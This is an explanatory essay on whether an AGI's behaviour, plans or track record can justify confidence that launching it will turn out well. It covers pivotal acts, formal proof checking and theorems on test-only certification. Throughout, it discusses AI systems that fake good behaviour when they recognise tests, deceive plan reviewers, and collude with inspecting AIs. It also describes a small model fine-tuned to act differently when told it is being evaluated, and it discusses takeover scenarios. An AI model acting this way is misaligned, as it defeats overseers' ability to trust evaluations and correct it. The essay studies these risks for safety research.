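# Nate Soares on whether behavior can show that an AGI will have good consequences

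## The question Soares asked and the scenario behind it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One of its oldest problems is how a developer could have good reason to believe, before launching a very powerful system, that it will do good. In November 2022 Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a short post on this problem. He wrote about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means a system able to do science and engineering at or above the best human level. He sorted the reasons people had offered for trusting such a system into three kinds and argued that none was yet good enough.

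The post appeared on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites that share many readers. It was an old draft, which Soares warned "probably isn't quite right in various ways", and he said he would otherwise never have published it. He wanted other researchers to respond by explaining how they expected to know that their favorite kind of AGI would have good consequences.

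### The 50% bar

Soares considers a hypothetical team about to launch an AGI. The team believes, with at least 50% confidence, that the AGI will carry out a pivotal act that ends the acute risk period in a good way. Soares asks why the team believes this.

The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AGI that destroys humanity. A pivotal act is an action large enough to end that period. The stock example is an AGI that designs microscopic machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on, so that nobody can train a dangerous rival. Soares called this a toy example and wrote that better options existed, but he named none, and one reader asked him for some. Another reader proposed gentler acts, such as making the world's computers far more secure, but conceded that this would make destroying humanity harder without stopping a true superintelligence.

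Soares did not ask for proof, and said that doing so would be crazy, but his question sets a higher bar than "safety" as he had defined it a month earlier. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), he had followed his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if launching it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AGI that sits idle easily meets that definition, but it fails the test in his November question because the acute risk period continues and somebody else may build the system that kills everyone. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said in the comments on the October post that people already know how to build AI systems that do not destroy the world, but do not have one that saves it. So the team in Soares's question needs reason to expect that its AGI will succeed, as well as reason to expect that it will not cause a disaster.

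### Three kinds of answer

One way to justify a launch is output evaluation, in which people trust the system because they have checked what it proposes to do. A bank manager who reads a payment order before signing it does not need to trust the clerk who wrote it. In the AGI case, the system would produce only a plan, and people would confirm that the plan works before anyone carried it out.

Heavy precedent means trusting a system because it has done well on many similar tasks. Passengers trust a bus driver this way when the driver has driven the route safely for years, even though they know nothing about what the driver is thinking. Developers would run the AGI on many tasks, train out the mistakes, and argue that the next task is similar enough to the earlier ones.

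With cognitive interpretability, developers trust a system because they understand how it arrived at its plans. Similarly, a teacher who watches a pupil work through a long division line by line can accept the answer without working it out separately. Developers who understood an AGI this well might not know what it would do next, but they could be confident that it had never considered killing anyone while forming its plan.

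Soares called all three "doomed". He thought that people cannot check a plan of the necessary size, that no pivotal act has a safe version to practice on, and that developers understand very little of what goes on inside the systems they train. He said his case against cognitive interpretability was the weakest of the three, and that many researchers were already focusing on it. He classed some proposals as hybrid approaches, which use a track record to justify confidence in an account of the system's thinking. His complaint was that he knew of no proposal that got a team to 50%, which is different from claiming that behavior can never count as evidence.

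### A world that one system could dominate

Near the end of the post, Soares disclosed an assumption he called "loud" in his thinking. He expected early AGI systems to be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world. He gave two reasons. He thought the world was "brittle" because some possible technologies, such as nanotechnology, would overturn the existing balance of power. He also believed that a shortage of good thinking is the main obstacle to much technological progress, so a system that thinks better than people could reach those technologies first.

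The assumption matters most to Soares's argument against heavy precedent. If the first AGI able to end the acute risk period could also take over the world, its developers cannot rehearse the real task where failure is survivable. Without the assumption, there may be a long series of systems, each a little stronger than the last, whose failures people can survive and study. Soares knew that many of his readers expected this smoother path. He admitted that he could not picture it concretely, asked for detailed stories of how it might go, and said that he was a poor guide to where confidence could come from in such a world. This is a large concession, because his verdict on track records then depends on a scenario that many of his readers did not accept.

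One reader asked Soares what examples or arguments he had besides nanotechnology, and whether he meant the atomically precise manufacturing described by the engineer Eric Drexler. Another, who claimed no expertise in military history, thought that an actor about 100 human-years ahead in technology would probably gain a decisive advantage with or without nanotechnology. A third pointed to public communication, arguing that societies have not worked out how to share and test information well in the digital age, so an early AGI with enough computing power and a good understanding of networks could sabotage the whole civilization. The same reader thought Google would have fair odds of doing this if it tried for five years.

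These replies support Soares less than they seem to. A century's lead would no doubt be decisive, but it is unclear whether any one system would ever get that far ahead while its rivals made no progress. Wrecking public communication could do terrible harm without putting anyone in charge of the world. Soares does not appear to have answered in the thread.

### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had written the fullest statement of the opposing view five months earlier, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He was replying to *AGI Ruin*, an essay in which Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect catastrophe. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky conflated two claims. He agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures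 before then. He pointed to toy models of alignment failure and to standards for understanding AI systems that researchers could already work toward.

Christiano disagreed with Soares about nearly every step leading up to this scenario. He argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have transformed human research and development, so the world will no longer resemble that of 2022. He expected AI to improve itself by doing research much as people do, getting gradually better at it, and thought that systems able to double the pace of AI research should also greatly speed up work on alignment. Christiano also doubted that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, he argued, and this training selects against systems that hold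 back. He therefore expected people to see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI could design nanotechnology.

Christiano himself saw a good chance that AI systems would disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, and he expected the world to become unrecognizable within years, possibly months, of AI having a large impact. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing would force anyone to solve it in time. He also said that he mostly stated his disagreements without arguing for them, so the list mainly records an expert's judgment. It does describe the kind of intermediate case that Soares could not picture. That case alone does not justify an estimate of 50%, because there is still a critical try, and the lessons from earlier systems still have to carry over to it.

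Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if one team reaches AGI suddenly, that team controls the process and everything depends on its technical care. The slower the change, the more useful it is to build the capacity to steer governments and companies. Alexander also reported Yudkowsky's reply that progress can look smooth in retrospect, once someone knows which quantity to plot, even if it didn't look smooth to the people living through it.

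### Objections to pivotal acts

Soares assumes in his question that one AGI will end the danger with one act. Christiano thought this was misguided because aligned systems could lower the risk in many ways at once, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow. He was blunter about plans in which a lab wins overwhelming power and uses it only to restrict powerful computers. He said the same power would let the lab dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see that power as a threat to their existence. He thought ordinary policy work was more likely to succeed, although its success would be unusual by historical standards.

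Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had criticized the reasoning directly in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He kept hearing people argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted the premises, except that he said "the world", not the group, lets other projects continue. But he denied that the conclusion follows. He argued that long before AGI, a lab will have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology, so the lab doesn't have to do the whole job itself, by force, at the last minute.

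Critch also thought that the intention alone does damage. A lab that plans to sabotage its competitors must hire people willing to be adversarial toward the rest of the world, who will have trouble trusting outsiders and, as the team grows, each other. Rival labs will hear of the plan, fear for their own safety, and race harder. Critch wanted humanity to have some way to shut down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones planning to build it.

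In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed instead that many states and companies each install part of an "AI immune system", with far better computer security and a network of devices that fire electromagnetic pulses at equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal's vagueness did not make it less frightening. He said someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused, and asked who that would be and what violence they would use. He explained that he had written "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are.

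Much of this disagreement is about whether institutions can be persuaded. One reader told Critch that people who favor pivotal acts mostly expect the United Nations and similar bodies to do nothing, and that assigning them the job does not change that. Bensinger and a commenter called aogara had the same argument under Soares's October post. Bensinger asked what would stop a world-destroying AGI once ordinary people could train one on a home computer. Aogara replied that governments and large companies would keep a sizable lead over individuals and could contain such a system after it appeared, and cited nuclear non-proliferation as evidence that governments can act competently. Critch did not predict that his distributed process would succeed, only that it was safer to attempt. If he is right, Soares's test no longer applies in its exact form, because no single launch has to save the world,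 but each institution that launches a powerful system would still need some reason to think the system will behave well.

### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. *IABIED Book Review*, a long survey of the debate, identifies the difficulty of alignment as the claim that informed critics dispute most. The book's argument about testing grew out of the 2022 post, and Yudkowsky and Soares state it most clearly in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

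They divide time into Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could kill everyone if it preferred to. A developer can run tests only Before, but the alignment achieved must hold After. They compare this with making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he can be trusted as dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, a very different option from any he has in the trial.

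Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power. The authors reply that an AI dumb enough to fall for this differs from one that sees a real opportunity and understands it in detail. A good enough theory of cognition might let developers predict the second AI's behavior from the first's, but the theory would be untested in the conditions that matter. They compare it to Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions in a thousand domains but would still fail if used to plan a delivery to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

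This version of the argument rests on fewer assumptions than the 2022 one. It doesn't mention a pivotal act or assume that a single AGI would dominate the world. The authors say a group of superintelligences policing one another would pose the same problem, because people would get only one try at setting the group up. Critch's objections therefore don't apply to this version, but Christiano's case for gradual progress still does.

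Reviewers disagreed about how much the book had established. Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that the authors do not fully explain. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected to the use of parables and vague theory in place of evidence. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare, judged the thesis unproven and listed what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists as one of the open questions. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but denies that anyone has shown it to be more than 98% likely. The philosopher Will MacAskill, answering *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noted that the book argues for much more than a 10% chance of ruin, and added that he too sees a need to slow the most explosive phase of AI progress.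 These objections to near-certainty do not settle the 2022 question, because a person can think extinction quite unlikely and still have no good account of why a particular AGI should be launched.

The most direct reply came from the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He found the authors' outlook too "binary". AI capabilities have grown continuously, though exponentially, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so he saw no single moment dividing Before from After. People who use AI also become more capable as it improves. He expected accidents to come well before catastrophe and to increase in size, giving developers more than one chance. In the comments, he wrote that there will be many Bobs, each doing real work with more responsibility than the last. He found it hard to believe that all of them would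 hide their intentions perfectly while still failing at other things.

Yudkowsky replied that the gap is between failures people can learn from and the case where "failure kills the observer", and that a smooth transition would still require generalizing across that gap. Barak answered that developers would generalize in small steps, from problems 1 through n to problem n+1, and that an alignment method would not go from working to failing completely after one more training run. He granted that AI systems deep in the world's infrastructure could cause damage up to extinction if they all turned malicious at once. He asked his critics what present-day evidence would change their expectations, and one named near-zero failure rates on the safety tests current models already face.

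Another participant described the remaining disagreement in terms of two capability levels. Suppose AI systems with hidden aims can reliably avoid detection above level X, and takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y. Developers can then catch and study such systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y, and the systems clumsy enough to get caught may differ in important ways from those that avoid detection. The same participant thought researchers would probably manage to study the problem in advance, but that the effort could easily go badly. Barak's small steps help only if hidden aims can still be detected somewhere between X and Y.

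## Judging an AGI by reviewing its plans

An AGI's hidden aims would do no harm if people could catch every bad plan before anyone carried it out. Output evaluation is attractive for this reason, but Soares required reviewers to know what the AGI will do so precisely that this knowledge "screens off" any worry about its alignment. This means that once a plan has passed review, learning whether a friendly or hostile system wrote it should not change anyone's estimate of how likely the plan is to turn out well.

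Ordinary checks fall well short of this. Suppose reviewers pass 90% of good plans and 10% of disastrous ones. A plan that passes is almost 99% likely to be good if it comes from a friendly system that writes good plans nine times out of ten, but only about 8% likely if it comes from a hostile system that writes 99 disastrous plans for every good one. To reach Soares's 50% with the hostile system, the reviewers would have to pass fewer than one in a hundred of its disastrous plans, even though the system would be designing them to get past review.

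### Too long to check or too open to approve

Soares argued that people cannot evaluate a plan powerful enough to end the acute risk period. He imagined the plan as an enormous string of bits for the AGI to send to its motors. Reviewers decode the string and find that it produces long strands of DNA. The DNA supposedly codes for a protein factory that can be used to build a general-purpose nanofactory, a machine that builds things from molecular parts. Soares thought the reviewers would struggle to confirm that this is "all and only" what the plan does.

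Reviewers could in principle confirm that the DNA codes for a protein factory by making some of it and seeing what it produces. Confirming that it does nothing else is harder, because they would have to rule out every other effect the molecules could have, including effects that appear only outside the lab or after a delay. The test might also be as dangerous as carrying out the plan, because a harmful molecular machine can do damage wherever somebody builds it.

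Soares had a separate objection to judging an AGI by plans that people can read. He wrote that "the real plan is less like a story and more like a tree". Such a plan might be to build a lab, run experiments, think about the results, build a protein factory that builds a nanofactory, and experiment with that until it becomes clear how to make nanomachines for a good pivotal act. Most of these steps depend on results that nobody has yet. With only twenty experiments that could each come out one of two ways, the plan would have more than a million possible courses. Reviewers who approve it are approving whatever the AGI later decides, so they have to trust its thinking and its idea of what is good.

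Avoiding one of these objections tends to raise the other. A plan that spells out every action is too long and strange to check, while a summary leaves the important decisions to the AGI. Reviewers could instead stop the AGI at every branch and approve one step at a time. That would solve the branching problem, but some steps, such as making the DNA, would still be just as hard to check.

### Point 30 of *AGI Ruin*

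Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in June 2022, in point 30 of *AGI Ruin*. If people could already carry out a pivotal act, they would not need an AGI for it, so the AGI's plan must rely on something it has figured out about the world that people have not. He thought people therefore could not use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He added that nobody could fully vouch for the plans of an unaligned human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them, so an AI whose plans people fully understand must be much weaker than they are in that domain. He concluded that no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world.

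This moves too quickly from not knowing something to being unable to check it. People often recognize a solution they could not have found, such as the answer to a crossword clue. An AGI could also explain the missing facts, and people could test them. Yudkowsky partly answers this in point 36 of the same essay, which discusses attempts to keep an AGI confined. He says that someone in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that nobody knew then. But a teacher could presumably have taught them those laws with the help of experiments. The later debate among Soares's readers was roughly about whether people could trust such a teacher.

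### Could people check a textbook on alignment?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. One commenter under Soares's post asked what would happen if an AGI wrote that textbook. The commenter believed that people could understand it well enough to be sure their next AI would be aligned. An AGI might also supply ordinary algorithms and knowledge that people could use to carry out a pivotal act themselves.

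The commenter claimed only that this is possible in theory. In practice, they expected any AGI able to write such a text to destroy the world first. To show that people might manage without using an AGI, they imagined an expert arriving from a far more competent fictional civilization, who could neither build an aligned AI nor tell anyone how to. They put the chance of doom above 85% without this visitor and at about 12% with one. These are one person's guesses about a fictional character, so they are weak evidence that such plans exist.

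Another reader replied that people might be unable to tell the real textbook from "a manipulative trick" that looked just like it, at least if a superintelligence had written it. Most people have found an argument compelling and realized much later that it was wrong. The first commenter answered that being fooled shortly after reading something is very different from being fooled after a group of smart people has spent months looking for loopholes. The commenter thought that even a superintelligence could not write a false textbook that survived such a review, although it might write a text that changed the world in some other way. But they accepted that a team in a hurry might build the AGI as soon as the textbook looked correct.

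A third participant granted that people can reliably judge some classes of plan, but there are other classes where people wrongly think they can tell a good plan from a bad one. Reviewers would feel equally certain in both cases, so their certainty that they would notice a problem is not enough. They need some further reason to think that the AI would not deceive them or search through dangerous plans, and they would then be relying on that reason instead of the review.

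The first commenter replied that people could identify classes of plan where it is hard to fool them and accept proposals only from those. The commenter expected some workable pivotal acts to be among them, but described this as a guess. The reply is a good answer to the objection if people can establish which classes are safe without relying on the AGI or on their own sense of certainty, but the commenter did not name such a class.

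Another commenter in the thread suggested how a team might try. The team would insist on a plan that humans can read and carry out, and have the AGI or narrower systems audit the whole plan and its parts. It would swap some words for synonyms to destroy hidden messages, and test the auditors on plans the AGI had not written. It would begin with small steps, such as earning money or getting a chosen candidate elected, so that the final plan could be simpler and a weaker AGI could write it. The commenter saw only a "narrow glimmer of hope" in this, and warned that it would be slow and might have lower odds of success.

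Yudkowsky had already objected to using one AI to check another. In point 35 of *AGI Ruin*, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a nanosystem, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips inspects it. The designer can commit to sharing the universe with any inspector that lets the design through. This works only if the two systems understand each other's commitments well enough to rely on them, which Yudkowsky expected only of sufficiently advanced AIs. A weaker inspector might still be useful, but the team would need evidence that it could follow the stronger system's plans.

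In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output, such as a piece of research, from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and how people built that AI. He observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. For example, a journal editor may check a paper's calculations but take the authors' word that they ran the experiment. People reviewing an AGI's plans can do the same, but they then have to consider the AGI's motives for whatever they take on trust.

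### Choosing the plan that looks best

Reviews can go wrong even when a system isn't hostile. Another commenter argued that output evaluation and the other approaches run too high a risk of false positives because they don't fully account for Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. An AGI that searches for the plan its reviewers will rate highest is using their rating as a target.

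Suppose each plan's rating is its true quality plus the reviewers' error. Choosing the plan with the highest rating favors good plans, but also plans that the reviewers overrate. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the winning plan's lead in rating over a typical plan is error. Searching more plans raises both the winning rating and its expected error. If a few plans fool the reviewers completely, those plans may get most of the top ratings in a wide enough search.

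Human errors are also easier to exploit than random noise. Yudkowsky noted in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* that people make regular, predictable mistakes when they rate an AI's work, and that a system that learns to predict their ratings will learn the mistakes too. A team could limit the damage by asking for only a few plans and accepting any that is good enough, but a narrow search is less likely to find a plan that can end the acute risk period.

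The commenter thought that this problem affects most alignment proposals, except for something like agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent with goals. So the problem is not a special reason to prefer a track record to a review. But it means that an AGI that doesn't want to deceive anyone could still give its reviewers a plan that only looks good.

### Where the check works

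An author's motives hardly matter when a computer can check a mathematical proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify. Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems.

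A person only has to read the one-line statement of the theorem and trust the checker, without reading those 13 million lines or asking what Claude was trying to achieve. This meets Soares's condition about as well as anything could, and it would work equally well for a theorem no human had ever proved. It also shows that a long plan isn't always hard to check. The DNA plan is hard to check because nobody has a short list of rules that settles what it will do.

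The same method now works for some questions about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, including those a fuzz test never tries.

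EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the program behind each of 239 tests is guaranteed to exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread. Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs. The guarantee doesn't rule out other kinds of bugs in the libraries, and Claude could not find a proof for some targets.

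This is closer to Soares's problem than pure mathematics is, because the theorem describes what a program will do when it runs. It is also fairly close to the gentler pivotal act that one of his readers proposed, making the world's computers far more secure, although proving that 239 test programs do not crash is a very small part of that.

### What a proof leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement is what they want. For example, a program that ignores its input and exits at once meets the requirement that it never crash, but it is useless. If an AGI could choose among all the programs that satisfy a formal requirement, Goodhart's law would apply again, to any gap between the requirement and what people meant by it.

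The software engineer Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argued that proofs need no outside review, but that the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker itself do. A proof makes a claim about every case, so one mistake in any of these can invalidate it. He wants people to say which properties of which program they have verified instead of talking about "formally verified software". Well-known verified systems, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, had bugs even after extensive peer review. He estimates that AI has increased the amount of such software perhaps a thousandfold, so reviewers have far more definitions and models to examine.

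Keles also notes that people discussing new Lean proofs consider whether an AI could have exploited a flaw in the checker. Such a flaw would make the prover's motives matter again, because a hostile system would have reason to look for it. This problem seems manageable, since a checker is a fixed program that experts can study and test for years. The requirements for a pivotal act would be much harder to get right. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, and says that there are guidelines and tastes for the seat but no mathematical formula. There is no formula for a good future for humanity either. A proof about the DNA plan would also need an accurate model of biology and of how people would react.

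In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is mildly encouraging for output evaluation, because the reviewers could recognize poor research without a formal test. But these agents fell short of the reviewers' standard, and Soares was worried about a system that can exceed it and may be trying to mislead its readers.

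In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about automating the parts of the field that resemble other sciences, where companies have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate research, though he sets aside AIs that deliberately sabotage the work. He is more worried about research that resembles philosophy or futurism, which is harder to evaluate and where people have a worse record. A textbook on alignment would probably contain both kinds of material. Months of expert review would be least reliable for the chapters of the second kind, which are likely to include those on how a system will behave once it is more capable than any that people have tested.

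## Judging an AGI by how it has behaved before

People who cannot check an AGI's plans can still look at what it has done, an approach Soares called "heavy precedent". He thought this would not work for a pivotal act, for three reasons.

Soares could not think of any pivotal act with safe analogs, meaning similar tasks that developers could practice many times without risking everything, and nobody had shown him a realistic one. He thought an AGI smart enough to design GPU-melting nanotechnology could probably work out when it was "playing for keeps". He also thought any AGI, whatever its goals, has a reason not to kill its operators in a toy world once it begins to realize the world is a toy.

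A friendly AGI behaves well in a test because it wants to. A hostile one also has reason to behave well, since it gains nothing real by attacking simulated people and would lose its chance to act later if its developers retrained it or shut it down. Their test records would therefore look the same. Correcting an AGI whenever it attacks someone in a sandbox doesn't help much, because it may learn not to attack people at all, or only not to attack them in a sandbox.

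Some of these premises are weaker than others. Soares based the claim that there are no safe analogs on the proposals he had heard, so one good proposal would refute it, and gradual progress might supply plenty of real tasks just short of a pivotal act. An AGI has an incentive to behave well during a test only if it plans ahead and cares about what happens afterward. An impulsive system, or one that expects its developers to replace it soon anyway, might misbehave at once and get caught. Tests should therefore work best on AIs that are bad at planning, which are not the ones Soares was most worried about.

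### What 500 clean tests are worth

An invented example shows how much depends on whether an unsafe AGI can recognize tests. Suppose a team starts out 50% confident that its AGI is safe. A safe AGI never misbehaves, while an unsafe one has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving in each test. The chance that an unsafe AGI passes 500 tests is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the AGI passes all 500, the team should be about 99% confident that it is safe.

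If an unsafe AGI would recognize every test and behave well in it, a clean record is certain whether or not the AGI is safe, so the team should still be 50% confident that it is safe. If only half of the unsafe possibilities would pass every test, the team's confidence should rise to about 67% once testing has ruled out the other half. More tests will not raise it further, because the remaining unsafe AGIs would pass those too.

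In general, let p be the team's starting confidence and q the share of unsafe possibilities that recognize every test. However many clean tests the team runs, its confidence can't rise above p / (p + (1 − p)q). A team that starts at 50% can reach 99% only if q is about 1% or less. Starting lower makes matters worse:

| Share of unsafe possibilities that recognize every test | Confidence after 500 clean tests, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
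|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 94% |
| Half | 67% | 18% |
| All | 50% | 10% |

A team that starts at 10% can easily pass Soares's 50% bar by testing if no unsafe AGI would recognize the tests, but it can't if half of unsafe AGIs would. The team can't learn from the test results which row of the table it is in.

### Two theorems

Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, puts part of this argument in mathematical form. An auditor reads transcripts of an AI's behavior in tests to judge whether the risk in real use is below some limit. Liu assumes that real use includes some bad situations that the tests never reach, and that the AI could be one that behaves differently in them. An unsafe AI can then copy a safe one in every situation the tests reach and fail in the others. Both AIs produce any given transcript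 with the same probability, so no statistical analysis of the transcripts can tell the two AIs apart.

If each test run has a small probability ε of reaching a bad situation, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε runs to have a reasonable chance of detecting the problem. If ε is one in a million, a thousand runs have at most a 0.1% chance of including a bad situation, and the auditor needs about three million runs for a 95% chance. This is true even if the AI can't recognize tests. In Soares's scenario, the bad situation is a real opportunity to take over the world, which no safe test can include.

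*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with AIs that do respond to signs of a test. Its theorem assumes that evaluators see only a finite set of interactions, that the AI may adjust its behavior to any clue that correlates with being tested, and that at least two possible sets of underlying aims lead to identical behavior in the tests and different behavior elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can show which aims the AI has. The proof takes a few lines. If two AIs have the same probability of every action at every step, they also have the same probability of every transcript.

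The last assumption nearly implies the conclusion. A developer needs to know how likely training is to produce an AI that behaves well only in tests, and neither theorem gives a probability for that. Santos-Grueiro explicitly does not claim that tests are useless or that good behavior implies deception. Liu also thinks tests remain useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk in conditions like the tested ones. To certify anything beyond those conditions, an auditor needs what Liu calls a bridge assumption, such as trusted evidence other than behavior or a restriction on how the AI can be built.

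Santos-Grueiro gave two demonstrations. In a simulated grid, agents had to reach a goal without falling into lava, and guardrails marked the safe route in every test layout. One agent's policy was to always avoid the lava, while another's was to take a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a second setting, where half of the layouts had no guardrails, the first agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

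He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on roughly 1,500 examples to answer every request with one label when he told it in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and with another when he told it that it was in real use. It always gave the right label on new requests. When he paraphrased those statements, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them.

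Santos-Grueiro takes this as evidence that ordinary training doesn't reliably rule out such switches. That seems too strong, because he rewarded the model for having one, so the result doesn't show whether a switch would develop when nobody is trying to create it. The failures with paraphrased announcements are also mildly reassuring, since an evaluator who varied the wording would soon have noticed something was wrong with this model.

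Developers could try to keep an AI from knowing whether it is in a test or in real use. In the same paper, Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any given behavior can differ between the two by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the AI has about which one it is in, measured in natural units. If I is zero, the AI must behave the same way in both. But if I is just 0.02, about 3% of what the AI would need to be certain, the probability can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

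### Raising an AGI that does not suspect a test

Some researchers have proposed keeping that information close to zero. Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), which appeared about six weeks before Soares's post, describes a plan to raise AGIs inside simulated worlds ("simboxes"). LOVE stands for learning others' values or empowerment. The agents would have brain-like designs and grow up together in a society that has never heard of computers. They would not know they live in a simulation, and would probably lack the concepts needed to suspect it.

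In the final test, one agent gains overwhelming power through magic. It can give up its own life to revive all the other agents and empower them permanently, or it can rule forever to their detriment. Human judges watch and can inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents never learn the verdict, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Cannell compares this with nuclear weapons testing, which engineers now do in simulation because real tests are too dangerous.

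A reader made a similar case in a comment on Soares's post, disputing his claim that an AGI able to carry out a pivotal act could recognize a test. The reader argued that recognizing a test depends on knowledge as well as intelligence, and that developers can withhold knowledge. However, an agent that has never heard of a computer also cannot design GPU-melting nanotechnology. The developers would have to launch a different agent, one that knows about the real world, and justify their confidence in it based on the agents they tested.

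Another reader replied that it matters whether the developers are testing a model or a training procedure. If they train a model in a sandbox, find it aligned, and then use it in the real world, the model has only been shown to help the sandbox's inhabitants, and it may not care about humanity in the same way. If they instead test a training procedure in sandboxes and run it again from scratch in the real world, they avoid carrying over a model's loyalty to the sandbox's inhabitants, but the procedure could reliably produce aligned models in sandboxes and misaligned ones outside.

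The same reader also distinguished between testing a theory and tinkering. Developers with strong theoretical reasons to expect alignment can use a sandbox to check their theory. Without a theory, they can only adjust the training until the results look good, and they have little reason to expect those results to hold in the real world, which differs from every sandbox, most obviously because it contains real humans. The reader would be very optimistic about a training procedure with a strong theory behind it, and thought Soares was criticizing the opposite case, a single model that developers had tinkered with.

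The first reader accepted most of this but doubted that a theory would come first, because deep learning has progressed mainly by tinkering. He wanted to find designs and early training that work in sandboxes, then train the real AGI in a similarly controlled environment and introduce it to the world gradually. Human-level agents in the sandboxes could stand in for humans, and the sandboxes should vary more than the real world does, so that reality falls within their range.

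Variety of this kind should help with many ordinary differences between worlds. But the plan depends on leaving computers, AI developers and the possibility of simulation out of every one of these worlds. The launched AGI will know about all of them, so reality still falls outside the range of these worlds in the respect that matters most to Soares.

One reviewer of Cannell's plan worried more about its cost. A simulated village might reveal a psychopath, but only a larger society would show how an AGI treats outsiders, and a world with few resources might make the AGI less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell answered that large populations add little expense because the agents can share most of their parameters. The reviewer saw some promise in the plan but expected it to fail by default, either because it would be too expensive to compete or because developers would release AGIs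 after too little testing.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith called the remaining gap between tests Before an AI could take over and its behavior After "generalization without room for mistakes". He separates the danger that an AI is faking good behavior from the danger that an honest AI changes in new conditions. If developers could rule out faking, they could study the second danger with ordinary experiments, training an AI in some safe situations and seeing how it behaves in others. A clean record would then be real evidence, but they would still have to extrapolate from it to a situation they had never observed.

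### Test results from 2026

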